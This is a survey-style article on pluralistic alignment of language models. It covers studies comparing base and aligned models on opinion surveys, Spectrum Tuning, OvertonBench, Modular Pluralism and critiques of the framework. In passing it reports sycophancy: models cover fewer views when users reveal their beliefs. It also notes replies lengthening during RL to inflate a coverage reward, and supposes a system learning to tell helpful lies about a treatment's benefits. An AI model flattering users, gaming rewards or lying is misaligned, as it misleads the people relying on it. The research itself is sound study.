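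In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three pairs of newer base and aligned models (one Qwen3 and two Olmo 3) answer 59 Pew questions about the economy in their own words, as if in an interview, instead of choosing answer letters. Another LLM then matched each reply to a survey option. The total variation distance from the public's answers was between 0.25 and 0.27 for the base models and between 0.37 and 0.46 for the aligned models. The base models were hardly better than an even split across the options, which scored 0.27, but they clearly beat it on a second measure that treats near misses, such as "agree" for "strongly agree", as smaller errors.

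The base models also reproduced some of the differences between groups, which random answering could not do. The researchers compared six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants, and the pairs that differed most in the survey tended to differ most in the base models' answers. The base models shrank these differences to about 70% of their size in the survey, while the aligned models roughly doubled them. But when the researchers asked the models directly for the percentages, the aligned model was more accurate than its base model in two of the three model pairs. The study is the best evidence so far that the 2024 finding is not just an effect of having models answer with multiple-choice letters, although it covers only one American survey from 2019.

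### Which part of the training is responsible?

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested models without asking for opinions, by telling them exactly how often to give each answer. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered A in all 200 attempts. When asked to describe the same distribution, it gave the right percentages.

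They then tested OLMo-2, whose developers have released every stage of its training. The average error, again in total variation, was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after instruction tuning, 0.41 after training on preferences, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Longer training alone does not seem to be the cause. A version of Qwen2.5 with much more training on code, but no instruction tuning, had an error of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the base model and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned one.

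*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports a similar loss on the World Values Survey but attributes it almost entirely to instruction tuning. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B spread its answers 1.22 times as widely as people did. Instruction tuning cut that ratio by 0.63, and preference training then restored 0.05. The two studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't establish how much preference training adds to the loss. Both show a substantial loss from instruction tuning alone, so replacing RLHF with another way of learning from ratings probably wouldn't solve the problem.

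These comparisons all use models with public base versions. Companies don't release the base versions of their strongest commercial models, so outside researchers cannot test whether the effect is larger or smaller in those models.

### Does the variety move into a single answer?

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, agree that an aligned model's replies vary less from one to the next, but argue that little of value is lost. They argue that the model combines several views in one longer answer, so it loses distributional pluralism but gains Overton pluralism.

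One study compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests, such as how to improve one's time management. Each version answered every prompt five times. On the controversial questions, the base model's replies averaged 37 words and the chat model's 412. GPT-4 then labelled each reply "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's replies took one side, while the chat model's were much more often "both" and varied much less between attempts.

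To check what the chat model left out, the researchers also had GPT-4 rate how useful each base model reply to the open-ended requests was and how much of it the chat model's answer covered. The replies that were covered least tended to be the least useful, and included off-topic text and stray computer code. This supports the view that some of the lost variety was noise.

The study is a good reply to the view that all variety is valuable, but it is narrow. Its main comparison uses one small model from 2023, with GPT-4 as the judge. Two sides also don't cover the whole Overton window, and some questions warrant only one. For example, the dataset includes the question of whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, where a "both" answer is closer to false balance than to pluralism. On OvertonBench, a later benchmark based on human judgments, models' coverage of people's views was still low.

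Combining several views in one response doesn't help with tasks that call for a single answer, such as a story. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compared five aligned models with human writers of Harry Potter fan fiction. On average, 47% of the human passages in a reference set had a close match among a model's passages, while 89% had one in an equally large sample of other human writing. The models mostly missed the unusual passages. The study didn't include base models, so it can't show how much of this narrowness comes from alignment training.

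### Spectrum Tuning

If the training is the cause, different training might be a remedy. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) first repeated the comparison on three newer models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B), using seven datasets that covered survey answers, personality items, film and book ratings, and random draws from an urn. Averaged over the three models, instruction tuning made the match worse on all seven. The paper describes this result as uniform, but its table shows that Llama improved on the urn task, the one exception among the 21 individual comparisons.

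Their scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024, because they are Jensen-Shannon divergences and the 2024 scores are distances. The divergence is the square of the distance. On GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma's divergence rose from 0.094 to 0.270, which is equivalent to a rise in distance from roughly 0.31 to 0.52. This is close to the older Gemma's rise from 0.36 to 0.52.

They also found that instruction tuning reduced what they call in-context steerability, the ability to adjust to new information in a prompt, such as a person's earlier survey answers. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. Much of the damage was overconfidence. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, tuning lowered its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but widened the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 1.5 to 22 percentage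 points. This matters for steerable pluralism as well, because a model may give too little weight to the examples a user supplies of their views.

Spectrum Tuning starts from the base model and works as follows:

1. The team collected more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, such as one person's survey responses, poems in a given form, or random numbers. They kept some tasks aside for testing.
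2. For each training task, they wrote a description followed by a series of example answers in random order, with the relevant question before each answer where there was one. They left out the description a fifth of the time.
3. The model learned to predict each answer from everything before it. Only the answers counted towards the loss, not the descriptions or questions.
4. The model went through the data once, since repetition would encourage it to memorize particular answers.

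The first answer is unpredictable, so the model does best by spreading its probability over all the answers that fit the description. With each further answer, it can narrow its predictions to suit the person or process that produced the data. The method returns to the prediction loss that rewards matching frequencies, but applies it to data chosen for its variety.

In 21 comparisons with the base models, Spectrum Tuning matched the target distribution better in 10, tied in 10 and did worse in one. The Spectrum-tuned models also put more than 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with only about half for the base models. The divergence scores don't reflect this advantage because they ignore the probability put on invalid answers.

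The new models performed about as well as base models on standard tests of general ability, and generally worse than instruction-tuned ones. They also often ignored requirements such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues suggest that good chat performance and a faithful spread of answers may conflict so much that developers will need a separate model for each, or a way to combine two models while generating an answer.

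## How have other researchers tested, used and criticized the framework?

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues recommended more research on how Overton-pluralistic existing models are. The most direct response so far is OvertonBench, a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Sorensen is one of the paper's five authors, so the benchmark is not an independent test of the framework.

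### OvertonBench

The benchmark scores each response by its coverage, the share of viewpoints in the question's Overton window that it represents. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions. The hard part is finding the window, and the team used people for this:

1. They recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three of 60 questions, which gave about 60 people per question. Fifteen questions were political, and the rest covered matters such as religion, family and work.
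2. For each question, participants wrote down their own view. They then rated eight models' responses from 1 to 5 for how well each represented that view.
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.
4. An algorithm grouped people who had voted alike. Each group counts as one viewpoint, and a response covers it if the group's average rating is at least 4.

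On gun control, the algorithm found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, the view that laws should be stricter (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%), so its coverage was 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by its share of participants raises the score to about 0.66. The other seven models scored zero on this question. A model can score zero even if it mentions people's views, since a reply that gives each side one sentence might earn a 3 from everyone.

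The eight models' average score, adjusted for question difficulty, was 0.39. Scores ranged from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3, and only Gemma's differed significantly from the average. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169. If a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight responses represents it, the score rises to 0.687.

A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would get a weighted score of 0.524. Only DeepSeek V3 beat that, with 0.530. So the models scored low because they often failed to satisfy even the largest group, not only because they omitted fringe opinions.

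Some viewpoints were held by very few participants. On a question about Russia as an ally, three models each covered four of the eight viewpoints, but only 6.8% of participants, or about four people, held those four. The unweighted score counts each of them as much as the viewpoint held by roughly 80% of participants. This follows the 2024 definition, which ignores how common a reasonable view is, but one person's pattern of votes is doubtful evidence that "large parts of the population" would agree with a view.

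Rankings also depended on the subject. The model o4-mini came first on the political questions but was significantly below average on the others, while DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the others.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with ratings from an earlier study in which people judged the political slant of models' responses. Coverage had a correlation of −0.41 with perceived neutrality, so models that represented more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted. This is plausible, because a bland centrist reply can look neutral while representing hardly anyone. But the comparison covers only 15 questions and seven models, and with seven models a correlation this strong would appear by chance about a third of the time.

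### Newer models and automatic judges

Developers have since replaced all eight models. In June 2026, Poole-Dayan and colleagues' project page still listed only those eight, and their scores for newer models come from an automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is given a participant's written view and ratings of other responses to the same question, then predicts how that person would rate a new one. On the political questions, it scored Grok 4 at 0.35, GPT-5.1 at 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro at 0.19, compared with 0.36 for o4-mini. On this evidence, newer models were not covering more viewpoints by late 2025.

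The judge is weaker than its headline figure suggests. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 for ignoring the response and predicting each person's average rating of the other seven responses. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's scores and the human ones, but they replaced the human ratings of one model at a time and kept those of the other seven. Ranking all eight models by the judge scores printed in the paper gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Much of the mismatch comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which moves from seventh place to first. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68.

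The team recommends using the judge to narrow down the candidate models and then testing the finalists on people. That seems right, because an automatic judge can cheaply screen out poor candidates but can't establish that people feel represented. This judge also can't reliably rank models whose scores are close.

Scores also depend heavily on how researchers define the window. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) adapted the OvertonScore to medical dilemmas with two options, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. Its window contained the ethical values that favour each option. Responses got credit for discussing those values, and average coverage was 0.86. Mentioning patient autonomy is much easier than satisfying the people who care most about it, so this result isn't evidence that models are more pluralistic about medicine than about politics.

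### What happens when users state an opinion

OvertonBench's questions don't include the user's opinion, though people often reveal theirs when they talk to a model. Mundada, Surana and colleagues tested the effect of revealing an opinion in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026), using a method called PluralEval. They collected about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal conflicts, split the comments into single opinions, and grouped similar ones. They then asked a model to list several opinions that people might hold about a thread, and an LLM judge checked how many of the groups the list covered.

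Coverage fell when the prompt revealed the user's own belief, even though the request was explicitly for a range of opinions. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. In a related test, GPT-4.1 was asked which of two opinions had received more votes on Reddit. Its accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.2% when the prompt included a biased belief.

The LLM judge here was also imperfect. It agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 pairs, where guessing would get about half, and its errors were mostly too lenient. Mundada and colleagues argue that this leniency affects every model equally, so comparisons between models remain valid. Reddit users are also not representative of the public. Despite these limits, a benchmark with only neutral questions probably overstates how much of the Overton window users see in practice.

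### Modular Pluralism

Other researchers have used the framework as a design goal. The best-known system is *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024), which combines a main LLM with a pool of smaller "community" models, each trained on text from a different perspective. It has a mode for each kind of pluralism:

- **Overton:** every community model comments on the query, and the main model merges the comments into one reply.
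- **Steerable:** the main model picks the comment that best fits the requested perspective and bases its reply on that.
- **Distributional:** the main model gives a set of answer probabilities for each community's comment, and the system combines them.

Feng and colleagues report that their system improved coverage of values by up to 50.3% and beat the strongest alternative by an average of 8.9% at reflecting requested social and political attributes. Simply instructing a model to be pluralistic did not consistently improve results, and often produced a rigid "on one hand" template. But the coverage test only checked how many values from the Value Kaleidoscope dataset, which GPT-4 had generated, appeared in the replies. It did not measure whether more people felt represented.

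The modular design makes it easier to see where a view came from, but Wu and Bodhwani identify two limits. The main model can't recover a perspective that no community model holds. And if every community model has equal weight, the result depends on how the designers divide the communities. In a system with one progressive, one conservative and one libertarian model, splitting the progressive model into two would raise the progressive share from a third to a half without any change in people's opinions.

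*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) gets better distributional results than Modular Pluralism without training any community models. It has an LLM write perspectives for people of different demographic backgrounds, then combines the answers that follow from each. On GlobalOpinionQA and a set of health questions, its error was 8.4% to 26.4% lower. Both methods' scores rely on the models' answer probabilities, which can differ greatly from the answers the models give when asked directly.

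### Training one small model to cover many views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, tried to get the same breadth from a single model. Their training has three steps:

1. They cleaned up ValuePrism, the dataset behind Kaleido, so that each situation had at least five distinct perspectives.
2. A larger model wrote example replies, each with a list of perspectives followed by a summary, and the small model learned to imitate them.
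3. The small model wrote several replies to each prompt, and reinforcement learning made the better ones more likely. The main reward was the share of the dataset's perspectives that a reply matched. Smaller rewards went to replies that avoided repetition and kept to the format.

A separate similarity model matches statements to perspectives, and each statement can match only one, so a vague sentence can't earn credit several times. Without the reward for avoiding repetition, replies kept getting longer during training, because the model could raise its coverage by writing more. However, neither reward penalizes a distinct view that nobody holds, so the training doesn't target validity.

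The table compares the trained model with systems that were explicitly instructed or designed to cover many views. The first test uses new situations from the dataset used for training, and the second uses an adjusted version of OvertonBench.

| System | ValuePrism test (0–100) | Adjusted OvertonBench (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, instructed to cover many views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after the new training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
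| Modular Pluralism, with Qwen3-14B as the main model | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, instructed to cover many views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training clearly helped the small model on both tests. The trained model beat GPT-5.4 by eight points on the first test but scored slightly lower on the second, so some of its lead on the first probably reflects familiarity with ValuePrism's style. It beat Modular Pluralism on both, which suggests that covering several views doesn't require several models. Automatic judges produced all these scores. The OvertonBench scores can't be compared with the human average of 0.39 because they come from a different judge than the one originally used.

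### Where the research has gone

Wu and Bodhwani surveyed work available by mid-October 2026 and sorted it by the kind of pluralism and by the people whose judgments defined success. Twenty-nine papers met their criteria. Because some papers belong in several categories, they account for 38 entries:

| Kind of pluralism | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
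| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |

Work by Poole-Dayan, Mundada, Fu and their colleagues makes up three of the four Overton entries. One likely reason for the imbalance is that surveys like Pew's already supply answer frequencies for countries and groups, while an Overton test needs someone to collect opinions and decide which count as distinct. The counts cover only the papers that one search found and accepted, and they don't show which approach works best. But the two zeros in the first row suggest a real gap, since none of the accepted papers tests whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

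### Whose judgments count?

Wu and Bodhwani's main criticism is that a claim of pluralism is incomplete unless it specifies whose judgments define success. A model could cover the range of American views on gun control but miss most Japanese views. Even specifying a population may not be enough, because a model can match the population's average while badly misrepresenting its subgroups.

This criticism is more an amendment to the framework than an objection to it. The 2024 definition of distributional pluralism already requires a reference population, and a jury-pluralistic benchmark requires a list of jurors. The criticism applies more strongly to Overton pluralism, whose definition leaves "the population" unspecified.

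The amendment is hard to apply to small groups. OvertonBench had about 60 people per question, so a group that makes up 5% of the public would contribute about three, far too few to map its range of views. Wu and Bodhwani accept this limitation. They ask researchers to report group sizes and uncertainty, and to use finer groups only where there is enough data.

### Are values more than a list of opinions?

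Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, argue that the three kinds of pluralism leave out how people come to hold values and settle conflicts between them. They draw on a different social theorist for each kind.

They argue that Overton pluralism reduces views to a list. They would have a model reason from social roles instead, following George Herbert Mead, who thought that people act on the expectations attached to their roles. In a hospital, for example, a clinician, an administrator and a patient advocate have different duties and accept different things as evidence, as well as holding different opinions.

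Some researchers think steerable pluralism treats a conflict of values as a matter of control, where someone sets the model's perspective and the model complies. They prefer Jürgen Habermas's idea that people should reach decisions by giving and challenging reasons, and suggest having several AI agents exchange claims, evidence and rebuttals under set rules. The programming library *Plurals* already supports this kind of exchange by having LLM agents with different personas deliberate and a moderator summarize the result.

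They criticize distributional pluralism using Pierre Bourdieu's account of society as a set of fields in which some people have more power than others to decide what counts as legitimate. They argue that this inequality has already shaped the opinions a survey records. They would weight each view by how common it is and by considerations such as expertise and fairness, and show users where it came from.

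The point about roles is a good one for systems that act within institutions, where knowing who is responsible for a decision matters as much as knowing the range of opinions. But roles don't remove the framework's hardest problem. Someone still has to decide which roles to include and how much authority each one has, just as someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. A jury-pluralistic benchmark can also already weight by fairness, by giving extra weight to the people who suffer most from a policy. Ratto and colleagues leave implementation and testing to future work, so there is no evidence yet that their design gives better results than a list.

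### Should pluralism apply only above a floor?

A more hostile criticism is that many human values don't deserve representation. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that people's actual preferences often damage the societies they live in. Where bribery is normal, for example, a model that matched local values would help users arrange bribes. They propose that every AI system should pursue competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Pluralism would cover only language, conventions and the wide range of trade-offs that respect those limits.

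Sorensen and colleagues could reply that they already let developers exclude harmful answers. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that the leading frameworks recognize a need for constraints, but object that the field treats constraints as secondary. In practice, the disagreement is largely about whether constraints or pluralism should take priority.

The order matters in some cases. A minimum standard of factual accuracy would keep a popular falsehood about vaccines out of the Overton window, while the 2024 definitions do not clearly exclude it. Such a standard also conflicts with the weighted sums in trade-off steerable benchmarks, which let a gain on one objective make up for a loss on another. Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a limit that no gain elsewhere can offset, because a system judged by outcomes could learn to tell helpful lies, such as exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that patients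 keep taking it.

Lawfulness is the weakest part of the floor. Laws differ between countries, and some governments require models to endorse particular claims. Kazeev and Phan concede that a developer facing such a requirement must either obey or leave the market. Their floor is "objective" in that outside evidence can test a model's accuracy, but deciding that accuracy should outrank loyalty or piety is still a value judgment. Many people would accept that judgment, so the floor is easier to defend as a widely shared choice than as a way to avoid value judgments.

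### One pluralistic model or many different ones?

Most of this work tries to make a single system serve everyone. Developers could instead align many models differently and let people choose among them. This would ease a concern raised in the 2024 paper, that unfairness grows when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

OvertonBench partly supports this idea. The best single model scored 0.42 and the eight together scored 0.687, so different models do satisfy different people. But the pooled score is probably too high, because a viewpoint held by only one or two participants gets eight chances at a rating of 4, and some of those ratings will be luck. Even together, the models missed almost a third of the viewpoints. To benefit, a user would also have to read all eight responses, and someone who picks one model they find agreeable may see fewer opposing views than before. Choosing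 between models is closer to steerable pluralism than to Overton pluralism.

Existing models also differ in ways that nobody seems to have planned. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, gave ten models 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights about the right to a fair trial. They estimated how much weight the court and each model gave to 45 features of a case, such as delays or access to a lawyer. They compared the two sets of weights on a scale where 1 means the same pattern, 0 no relation and −1 the opposite pattern. The results ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, two models from the same company. Neither price nor general benchmark scores predicted how closely a model matched the court. An organization that chooses a model by price or benchmark scores is also choosing a set of values, probably without realizing it.

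Steering can close some of these gaps. When Weller and Barkett described the court's weighting in the prompt, GPT-5.4-nano's score rose by 0.91. Steering worked much less well on a second task, judging loan applicants from historical German credit data. The five models they tested on this task approved between 5.5% and 68% of the same applicants, and none came close to matching the bank's policy even with its weighting in the prompt.

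Part of the reason was that the models gave less weight than the bank had to applicants' sex, marital status and status as foreign workers. This is a failure by the definition of steerable pluralism, but the right behaviour by most modern standards. The case also raises a difficulty for the many-models approach, since a bank that wanted to keep its old policy could look for a developer whose model would apply it.
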